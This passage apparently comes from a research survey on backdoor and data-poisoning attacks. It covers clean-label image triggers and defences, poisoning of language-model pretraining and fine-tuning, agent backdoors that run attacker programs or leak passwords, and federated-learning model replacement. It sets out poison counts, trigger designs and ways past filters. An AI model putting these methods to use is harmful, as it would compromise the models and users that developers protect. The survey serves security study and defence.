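The pretrained layers made the Hello Kitty trigger much harder to plant, but the random pattern worked with just 11 images. An attacker who did not know which network the victim used would have had little reason to expect this. Some triggers also failed on the first network. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images to hide them from inspectors, 57 images with sunglasses still gave an attack success rate over 90%, but 57 with large black-framed glasses gave only 7.25%. They suggest that the sunglasses were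 easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

A blind attacker can guard against a poor choice of trigger by adding more poisoned images. With 577, less than 0.1% of the dataset, every glasses trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time. Measuring poison as a share of the whole dataset understates its share of the target's images. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so even 57 poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of those labeled with a typical target's name.

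The researchers could also see which settings worked, whereas their attacker would have had to choose how strongly to blend the pattern into the training images without seeing the results. With 115 images and the random pattern, the attack's success rate was 69% or 97%, depending on that strength.

### Clean labels

The attacks so far use dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an image of one class and labels it as another. Anyone who looks at a stop sign labeled "speed limit" can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This is the only option for some attackers, such as a person who contributes photographs of themselves to a face dataset and can't alter anyone else's.

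Correct labels make the trigger harder to learn. The model can already recognise the image from its ordinary features, so p is high and the factor 1 − p is small. In the linear classifier above, 20 dirty-label poisons with p = 0.01 push the weights towards the trigger with a combined strength of 20 × 0.99 = 19.8. If the labels are correct and p = 0.95, the strength is 20 × 0.05 = 1. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, an arbitrary trigger worked only when it appeared on a very large share of the target class, such as 70%.

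Later work has tried three ways to make a small number of poisons work on an unknown pipeline. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a public pretrained network to choose which images to poison. *Checkerboard* derives the trigger mathematically in advance. The third way is to optimise the trigger on a surrogate model, as in *Narcissus*, *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

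| Attack | Labels | What the attacker knows | Poison fraction | Highest success | Lowest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images chosen with a public network (Yang and colleagues) | Dirty | The clean training set | 0.04% of CIFAR-10 | 99% (DenseNet-121) | 90% (a small transformer) |
| Fixed trigger (*Checkerboard*) | Clean | Target-class images | 0.04% of CIFAR-10 | 99% (DenseNet-121) | 36% (ViT-Small, a transformer) |
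| Optimised trigger (Zeng and colleagues) | Clean | Target-class images and the general task | 0.05% of Tiny-ImageNet | 86% | 0.5% (a later trial on CIFAR-10 at 0.04%) |
| Optimised trigger (Feng and colleagues) | Either | Public substitutes for the model and data | 0.01% of CIFAR-10 | 100% (VGG13) | 88% (a small transformer) |
| Optimised renaming in program code (Chang and colleagues) | Dirty | Public code from other collections | 5% of each code collection | 97% | 77% |

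The rows are not a ranking, since the attacks differ in trigger strength and in how the victim trains.

### Choosing the images with a public network

Yang and colleagues' attacker can read the whole clean training set, which is realistic when the victim uses a public dataset, but cannot see the architecture, training settings or finished model. The attacker passes every image outside the target class through a public encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They then group the images into one cluster per planned poison and poison the image nearest the centre of each cluster. The selected images represent the variety of the dataset, so few are redundant.

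With a small pixel patch as the trigger and 20 poisoned images out of 50,000, this selection gave 98% success on ResNet-18, against 81% for random choice, so the trigger and the false labels account for most of the attack's success. Selection also makes the result more predictable, which matters to an attacker with only one attempt. On Imagenette, a ten-class dataset of larger photographs, random choice averaged 68% over five runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, while selected images averaged 96% with a standard deviation of under 2.

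Success still depended on the victim's settings, falling to between 86% and 92% when the victim trained with Adam, a common alternative to the standard optimiser. The choice of selection method was also based partly on testing. An attacker relying on theory alone might have chosen a rival rule, which spreads the poisons so that no image is far from one of them, but that rule averaged about 51%.

### A trigger fixed by theory

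*Checkerboard*'s attacker uses a general fact about photographs: neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. A pattern that breaks this rule as strongly as possible should stand out from everything else in the picture. Let gᵢ, between −1 and 1, be the relative change in brightness at pixel i. The attacker looks for the pattern that maximises

λ Σ(gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σgᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours and λ and β are positive constants. The first term is largest when every pixel changes in the opposite direction to its neighbours, and the second when every change is as big as allowed. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves both, whatever the values of λ and β.

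On CIFAR-10, a checkerboard that changed each pixel by at most 4% of the brightness range gave 96% success on ResNet-18 with 20 poisoned images and 74% with one. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.6% with 20 images, so a fixed trigger needs careful design. The theory is incomplete, because horizontal and vertical stripes score equally in the formula on a square image, yet success was 58% with one and 84% with the other.

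Attacks on larger photographs needed far more poisoned images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the success rate was 59% with 460 poisoned images and 84% with 520. Those 520 images were only 0.4% of the whole dataset but 40% of the target class, a share that few outside contributors could supply. A blind attacker would not know at what number of images success rises this steeply, and would have to add many extra images to be safe.

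The clearest failure to transfer was on transformers. Two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached only 36% and 50% with 20 poisons, and 54% and 76% with 100. A pretrained transformer that the victim fine-tuned on the ImageNet classes reached 79%, close to the 82% and 85% of two convolutional networks. The weakness may therefore come from training an architecture that needs a lot of data on a small dataset, which also lowered clean accuracy. The attacker can partly compensate, without any feedback, by making the trigger stronger when using the model than it was in the training data. With the trigger at double strength, the two transformers trained from scratch with 100 poisons reached 95% and 99.9%.

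A blind attacker also cannot check how the victim processes images. Moderate blurring reduced success on CIFAR-10 almost to zero because it averages away single-pixel contrasts. A coarser checkerboard of two-by-two blocks, with five times as many poisons, brought success under blurring back up to 51% to 71%. Without blurring, the coarser pattern reached only 34% with 20 poisons. The better trigger therefore depends on whether the victim blurs the images.

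### Triggers optimised on surrogates

Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who has examples of the target class and knows the general task, such as face recognition, but not the other classes. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these examples and on public images of unrelated classes, then looks for one small pattern that makes the surrogate more confident that an image belongs to the target class. Such a pattern contains features typical of the class, which the victim's model should also learn to use. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, poisoning 0.05% of them made the attack succeed 86% of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks succeeded at most 1.7% of the time at that fraction, even with access to all the training data.

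Later trials of the same attack had widely different results. *Checkerboard* measured 0.5% success with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, although the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. Feng and colleagues measured 39% on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of only 0.01%. Success was 91% in a third trial, described below, with 1% of the images poisoned. *Checkerboard* set its own limit on trigger strength for its comparison, so its result does not refute the original one. But a blind attacker who relied on the published success rate could easily have ended up with an attack that almost always failed.

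Feng and colleagues instead optimise a trigger to make images of every class look alike to the surrogate and to place them in the sparsely populated region between classes. Few clean examples there hold the model's decision boundary in place, so a few poisoned images can move it. In the setting where the attacker knew least, poisoning five CIFAR-10 images gave an attack success rate of at least 99% on three convolutional networks. With a convolutional surrogate, the rate on three transformers was 88% to 97%.

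A trigger optimised like this may also mislead clean models, as an adversarial patch does. A high success rate is therefore good evidence of a backdoor only if the same trigger fails on a clean model. *Checkerboard* tested its own trigger on clean models, which gave the target answer at most 5.2% of the time.

Chang and colleagues tested surrogates trained on different data from the victim model. Their victims generate a name or a short summary for a piece of program code, so they are not strictly classifiers. The attacker renames variables without breaking the program and pairs the altered code with a fixed output. An older attack, AFRAIDOOR, also optimises the new names on a surrogate. When the surrogate and the victim were both trained on a collection called Py150, AFRAIDOOR succeeded on 76% of triggered inputs in the naming task. With surrogates trained on two other collections, it succeeded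 on 66% and 63%.

The newer attack lost almost nothing, scoring 77% in all three cases. It trains the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights θ where the loss remains low even after the worst small change d:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + d), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

A trigger found on such a surrogate should depend less on the surrogate's exact weights, so it should work better on a model trained on different code. Without this step, average success on Py150 victims fell from 77% to 72%, so the step accounts for only part of the improvement. All of these attacks poisoned 5% of the training data, over 100 times the fraction in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

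A simpler attack inserts the same useless line of code every time, and it transfers well without a surrogate. But KillBadCode, a defence that looks for unnatural code, caught nearly all of these examples and reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The optimised names still succeeded 70% to 91% of the time on one of the two victim models after the same defence. A simple fixed trigger is the better choice when the dataset is unknown, but a blind attacker usually doesn't know the defence either, which favours a subtle trigger.

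### Cleaning the data

Defenders can try to remove the poisoned examples before training. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) start from a small set of images that an expert has already labelled as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they assume 22 such images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on other photographs, measures how closely each remaining training image resembles these 22. SAGE then averages their labels, giving more weight to closer matches, to estimate the probability that the image is poisoned, and deletes it if that probability is at least 50%.

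The researchers tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. It cut the success rate of *Narcissus* from 91% to 13%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.8%. The other three attacks use fixed triggers and select the most influential target-class images to carry them. SAGE cut their success rates from 90–94% to 27%, 34% and 46%, with little loss of accuracy. A rival defence, FLARE, cut all three rates to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the models were right only about half the time.

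Han and colleagues used the settings of a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues to test SAGE on three related attacks that use no trigger and target a single image. SAGE removed at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It also removed between about 270 and 510 clean images, a small share of the 50,000 in the dataset.

SAGE's most demanding assumption is that the victim has two confirmed poisons. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that alter an image but keep its label. Poisons are also harder to find when there are few of them. Someone checking CIFAR-10 images at random would come across a poison about once in 100 images if there were 500 poisons, but only once in 2,500 with *Checkerboard*'s 20. PoisonSpot, an automatic detector built for clean-label backdoors, found 5% of the *Checkerboard* poisons and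 wrongly flagged 74% of the clean images. SAGE is therefore more useful to a victim who already has evidence of an attack, perhaps from investigating a security incident, than to one screening a new dataset.

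## Experiments that poison data for language models

Twenty poisoned images among 50,000 can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. Large language models train on billions or trillions of words. Early studies assumed an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of those words, which is an enormous amount of text for the biggest models. Later experiments showed that simple backdoors need far less text, but they also found attacks whose success depends on the percentage and others whose success no simple rule predicts well.

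### Training in stages

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the loss is the average of −log p over a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. This phase is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the better of two answers more likely than the worse one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that meet a goal, such as passing an automatic check.

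Someone who plants text on the web can influence only the pretraining data. They act months or years before the final model exists, and don't know which pages the developer will keep, how large the model will be or what post-training will follow.

Attackers also lack the computing power for a full-scale test run. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, needed four and a half days on 16 high-end chips to pretrain a model with only 4 billion weights, and the largest models have many times more. Even an attacker with enough chips would lack the developer's exact data. The realistic option is to pretrain a small surrogate, and the usefulness of that test depends on how well the behaviour of small models predicts that of large ones.

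### A fixed share of the pretraining data

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining and follow the effects through post-training. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The attacker could add documents amounting to 0.1% of the tokens but knew nothing about the architecture, the post-training, or the fixed format the victim model would use to mark turns in a conversation. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five other models, none of which matched the victim's.

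| Attack goal | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: answer with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction: repeat the user's prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Models with more than 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking: comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
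| Belief manipulation: favour one product over another, or state a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Belief manipulation affects everyone who asks about the topic, so it is not a backdoor. Among the three backdoors, an attacker planning without a test run could have expected the one that produces gibberish to survive post-training. The post-training data did not contain the trigger, so it did not correct the model's response to it.

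The failure of jailbreaking was harder to predict. Safety training directly discourages harmful answers, which was a reason to expect failure, but Hubinger and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the trigger changed their models' answers to harmful requests, often into rambling text, and suggest that the models may have been too weak to answer coherently. An attacker who tested the attack on a small surrogate model would therefore not have known whether it would also fail on a more capable one.

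Zhang and colleagues then lowered the fraction of poisoned data in the denial-of-service attack in steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. But all the models had trained on the same amount of text, so the fraction and the amount of poison fell together, and the results could not show which mattered.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated two of the attacks, context extraction and denial of service, while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The poison made up 0.1% of the data for context extraction and 0.01% for denial of service, and each attack had its own trigger. Nine unrelated experiments shared the training run, and all ten experiments together altered 1.8% of the data. Both backdoors worked, and without the triggers the model behaved much like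 a clean one. Context extraction worked even in a model with 179 million weights. The backdoors' success alongside the other experiments suggests that an attacker may not need to know what else the training data contains. The study doesn't show whether the backdoors survive safety training, because Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the models before any took place.

### A nearly constant number of documents

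Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is to use about 20 tokens per weight. If an attack's success depended on the fraction of training data that was poisoned, an attacker would need over 20 times as much poison for a model with 13 billion weights as for one with 600 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by keeping the number of poison samples fixed while increasing the size of the models and datasets.

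The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models. A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was again meant to cause denial of service. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

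Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also tended to appear after each model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

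An attacker who had relied on the 2024 results would have prepared too much poison. For the largest model, 0.001% of the data is 2.6 million tokens, about six times what was needed, and 0.1% is more than 600 times. The excess takes more effort to prepare and makes discovery more likely, but the backdoor still works. For a blind attacker, the study's most useful lesson is probably that a cheap test on the 600-million-weight model would have given the right count for the 13-billion-weight model. Without any test, the attacker could not have known that the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents.

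The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poison count mattered far more than the size. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which the attack success rate with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n is roughly

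(2/n)^(0.9^β)

Setting this equal to a desired success rate s gives 0.9^β = ln(1/s) / ln(n/2). When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(n/2) rises only from 6.2 to 10.8, so the attacker needs about ln(10.8/6.2) / ln(1/0.9), or five, more poisoned examples, whatever the value of s. The formula is less reliable for the total number of examples needed. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 examples, fewer than the experiments needed, and Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

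In the Anthropic study *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) needed only about 32 poisoned examples to backdoor a model that screens chatbot requests for danger, whether the training set had about 8,000 or 33,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs is constant only for a given attack and training method. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to send a user's passwords to the attacker when the date given to the model was in 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. Whether the backdoor took hold again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but it never did with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data.

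Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%, despite almost identical training losses. An attacker who cannot test should therefore aim well above any published threshold, especially since poison sets of the same size can differ in strength.

### Density, timing and later training

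Souly and colleagues tested how the arrangement of poisoned examples across training batches affects the attack's success. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and used a backdoor that switches the model's output to German. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch.

The spacing between poisoned batches made little difference. When each poisoned batch contained more poison, the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An attacker who plants documents on the web can't control how they are batched, but a few hundred documents scattered through a large dataset will mostly land in different batches anyway, which favours the attacker.

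The amount of clean text before the poison also mattered little. The researchers took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. About four batches were enough to implant the backdoor each time. Clean training after the poison weakened the backdoor slowly, at rates that were hard to predict. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data all produced success rates near 100% at first, but those rates then declined differently.

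The order of the training examples had a greater effect in fine-tuning. Scattering the poison evenly worked best. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed erased its effect. Poison at the end worked with at least 100 examples and a constant learning rate, but failed if the learning rate shrank towards zero, as it does in many training schedules. Cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 experiments raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, so an attacker who knew the required number at one learning rate could fail completely at another.

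The figure of 250 documents applies to models that have only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, but they simulated it on Pythia by fine-tuning the backdoored model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the success rate fell almost to zero. This test favours the defender because it trains directly against the backdoor's behaviour. Real safety training also trains directly against jailbreaking, but developers have no particular reason to train against a behaviour they don't suspect.

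### Backdoors in agents

Hu and colleagues put poisoned models through a complete and otherwise clean post-training process. The models became agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When a trigger was present, the backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produced the malicious command.

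With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the file-path backdoor succeeded on 93% of requests in the model with 4 billion weights, with a 51% success rate for a single attempt. The rare string reached only 10%, although it resembles the triggers that had worked well for making models produce gibberish.

The form of the documents mattered even more. Documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose produced the 93%, while documents that imitated chats, as in the 2024 experiments, reached only 3%, even though that earlier design had a good record.

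This backdoor also needed much more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, covering three model sizes, and the success rate was zero every time. Their results with 50,000 documents and the rare string fit neither a rule based on count nor one based on fraction:

| Model size | Pretraining data | Poison fraction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
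| 1.7 billion weights | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion weights | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each row is a single run, so chance could explain much of the pattern. When the researchers repeated the 0.1% file-path attack on the middle model with three seeds, success ranged from 24% to 84%. The results don't refute the constant-count rule, but they show that the count found for gibberish doesn't carry over to a more complicated behaviour. Small surrogates were also less helpful than in the gibberish experiments. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the file-path backdoor averaged 13% success on the smallest model and 93% on the largest, so an attacker who tested on the smallest might have abandoned an attack that worked well on the largest.

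### An attack that follows the fraction

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives a model a hidden attitude. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. When the target was Catholicism, for example, the student often named it as its favourite religion. The basic attack is not a backdoor because it has no trigger, but the researchers also built a version that has a trigger.

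To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction, they fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model on 5,000 or 10,000 examples with varying amounts of poison. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, the 2,000 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset worked as well as the 4,000 in the larger one. This appears to contradict Souly and colleagues.

One explanation reconciles the two results. Clean examples oppose a broad change of attitude, because each one shows the model answering in the normal way. They leave a rare trigger alone, because they never contain it. A simple calculation makes the difference clear. Let p be the probability that the model shows the attacker's behaviour on some type of input, and f the share of the training examples of that type that show it. The average loss is

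−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = f. For a broad attitude, the clean answers count as examples of the same type, so f is 0.4 in both of the mixtures. With a rare trigger, every training example that contains it is poisoned, so f is 1 however much clean text surrounds it. What the poison count then determines is how far training moves p towards 1. The calculation ignores the way real models generalise between different inputs, so it explains the direction of the results and not their size.

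A direct test would plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger, and vary the number and fraction of poisoned examples separately in each case. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this. Draganov and colleagues compared mixtures for one target and one student model, and did not vary the amount of poison in the version with a trigger. Besides lacking a trigger, their attack differs from the gibberish backdoor in several ways, including the behaviour it plants, the stage of training and the subtlety of the poison.

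The best indirect evidence comes from Pallakonda and colleagues, who measured the same behaviour with and without its trigger. Each of their clean examples was an ordinary conversation with an earlier date, which directly counters learning to steal passwords regardless of the date. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, while the balance between poisoned and clean examples affected whether it stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. These results are close to what the explanation predicts.

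*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found something similar with handwritten digits. Clean digits of the same kind as the poisoned ones tied the behaviour to its trigger, but the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples no matter how many clean ones the researchers added. Draganov and colleagues also strengthened their attack by replacing the clean examples with poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as sums. This fits the idea that clean data counteracts the poisoning, although the narrow answers may also have contributed to it.

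The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues are weaker evidence than they first appear. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Only the rest of the data, which consisted of harmless instructions, grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when a victim adds many more refusals, the examples that most directly oppose harmful answers.

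The explanation is probably broadly right. If so, an attacker who uses a rare trigger can plan without knowing the size of the dataset, but one who wants to change a model's general attitude needs to know it. Belief manipulation may fall in between. It uses no trigger, but few web pages compare two particular printers, so a small amount of poison could make up most of the text on that question.

### Transfer between models and failures without warning

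The hidden attitudes passed between model families, whereas earlier attacks that used seemingly unrelated data had mostly failed unless teacher and student started from the same model. Draganov and colleagues used Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 as teachers, and in nearly every combination the attitude transferred to all four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2). An attacker could therefore expect some effect without knowing the victim's model, but tests on three further students showed that its strength was hard to predict. Strength was measured as the percentage of times the student named the target as its favourite, which clean-trained versions never did.

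| Student model | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Reagan was by far the better target on Qwen and by far the worse one on Gemma. In a larger trial with 30 public figures, the attack worked for many of them, but its strength varied widely. Figures the model already favoured tended to be easier targets, but this was a poor predictor for the largest model tested. GPT-4.1, used as the teacher, failed to produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin, perhaps because its safety training kept it from playing the role.

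For the version with a trigger, the researchers instructed one model to favour Reagan when rewriting the requests and then to favour Catholicism when writing the answers. They mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Student models trained on the mixture favoured Catholicism more when a request mentioned Reagan. Mentioning the United States had a similar but weaker effect, so the trigger was not very precise. The reverse pairing, in which Catholicism was supposed to trigger a liking for Reagan, worked much worse. Nothing about the design suggests which direction should succeed, so an attacker would have had to guess without a test run.

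More conventional backdoors can be just as erratic. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared several across models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and found no clear pattern by size. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications had a success rate of nearly 100% on models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, but only 2% to 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. Another, which changed the sentiment of the output, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 and 70 billion. An attacker who extrapolated from tests on small models would have mispredicted how both backdoors performed on some larger ones.

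Draganov and colleagues tested 11 dataset-level defences against the hidden attitudes, including a language model that knew the target and the method and looked for suspicious examples. On the four main targets, neither that judge nor a filter based on unusual word frequencies removed more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Rewriting every answer in different words did more, cutting the success rate for Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%, though the researchers called the reduction marginal. It made little difference in some other cases.

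The same two filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. An attack that uses a rare trigger needs few poisoned examples, but they may be easy to filter out. Examples that carry a hidden attitude are very hard to filter out, but in these experiments they had to make up a large share of the fine-tuning data.

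## Experiments in federated learning

A malicious participant in federated learning is only partly blind. Unlike someone who poisons a dataset, they receive the shared model during training and can adjust the attack between rounds. Researchers have used this advantage to plant backdoors from far fewer compromised sources than data poisoning needs. Since 2019, researchers have also argued about whether such attacks would work on a real system, which may have millions of participants and may limit how much each one can change the model.

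### What a participant can see

Federated learning suits data that people would rather not hand over, such as what they type on their phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri as examples of its use. In each round, the server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model. Each participant trains it on their own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one they received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. This procedure is called federated averaging.

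A participant picked by the server receives every weight of the shared model. A malicious participant can run the model on triggered inputs to measure the attack success rate, or compare it with an earlier version to see how it has changed. The attacker does not see other participants' data or individual updates, often doesn't know how many participants there are, what settings the server uses or how it treats suspicious updates, and can't choose when the server will pick them again. The server may not see individual updates either, because some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects honest participants' privacy but also prevents the server from singling out a malicious update.

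All this assumes an attacker who has broken into the training software on a device. Shejwalkar and colleagues also describe a weaker attacker, who feeds false data to an app that otherwise works normally. This attacker is fully blind, because they never see the model and must choose the false data before training starts. Testing the keyboard on their own phone would not help, because production systems keep the model in use separate from the one in training.

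### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced the best-known attack by a participant who can see the model. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in 2020. It writes the server's averaging rule as

Gᵗ⁺¹ = Gᵗ + (η/n) Σ(Lᵢ − Gᵗ)

Here Gᵗ is the shared model at round t, Lᵢ is the model that participant i returns, and the sum runs over the m participants picked for that round. The total number of participants is n, and η is the server's learning rate, which controls how far the shared model moves in each round. If η = n/m, the new shared model is the average of the returned models.

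A participant who trains on poisoned data and returns the result honestly achieves little, because the server multiplies their update by η/n and adds it to many clean ones. Suppose instead that the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants the next shared model to equal X. Setting Gᵗ⁺¹ = X and solving for the attacker's own submission L gives

L = Gᵗ + (n/η)(X − Gᵗ) − Σ(Lᵢ − Gᵗ)

where the sum now covers only the honest participants. The attacker can't see those updates. Late in training, however, they point in different directions and largely cancel out, so the attacker can leave the sum out:

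L ≈ Gᵗ + (n/η)(X − Gᵗ)

The attacker scales the update up by n/η because the server will scale it down by η/n.

For example, an attacker might want to change a model's only weight from 2.00 to 2.05, with n = 100 and η = 1. An unscaled update of 0.05 moves the shared weight by only 0.0005. Scaled up 100 times, the update is 5, so the attacker submits 7.00 and the server's rule moves the weight to 2.05. If nine honest updates add up to 0.1, the weight ends at 2.051, which is close enough. Early in training, the honest updates may all move the weight in the same direction. If each of the nine were 0.3, the weight would end at 2.077, an error of more than half the intended change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in very early rounds also faded quickly, because the model was still changing a lot.

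An attacker who doesn't know n or η can find the factor by trial and error. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising it every round and measuring how well the shared model performs the backdoor task. In the one-weight example, a factor of 20 would move the weight to 2.01, a fifth of the intended distance, so the attacker could infer that the factor should be five times as large. In a real model, the honest updates would make this estimate less accurate. The attacker also has to receive the model again soon after each attempt, which is unlikely for someone with one phone among millions.

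The estimate need not be exact. In a test where the correct factor was 100, smaller factors still gave a high attack success rate, and larger ones did not ruin the model's accuracy on its main task. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) later wrote in *Attack of the Tails* that model replacement requires near-perfect knowledge of the number of users and similar settings. That claim seems too strong given this test, at least when the server does not restrict the size of updates.

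### Results on images and text

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on image recognition and on next-word prediction, treating each Reddit user as one participant in the second task. They used semantic triggers, such as the colour of a car.

| | Image recognition | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10 | One month of Reddit posts |
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
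| Picked per round | 10 | 100 |
| Scaling factor n/η | 100 | About 100 |
| Example of a backdoor | Label green cars "bird" | Complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" |
| One attacker in one round | Almost 100% success at once | Almost 100% success at once |
| Repeated attacks | 1% of participants did as well as 20% using data poisoning | 0.01% of participants gave 50% average success |

Data poisoning without scaling failed completely in the single-round tests. Model replacement needed eight participants to reach the 50% average on text. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of all participants, or about 2,000 people, according to the results section, although the introduction gives 400. With eight attackers among 83,293 participants and 100 places per round, the server picks an attacker about once every 100 rounds. The average covered 100 rounds, so in many of the runs it probably reflects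 one successful attack and whatever remained of the backdoor afterward.

After a single attack, the backdoor for green cars faded faster than the one for cars in front of striped walls, perhaps because green cars looked more like the honest participants' own pictures. Even a weak text backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Text backdoors were harder to erase because 94% of the text model's weights represented individual words. Participants update those weights only for words in their own data, so few of them overwrite the weights for a rare phrase. One attack could also plant ten text backdoors, each with at least 90% success, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

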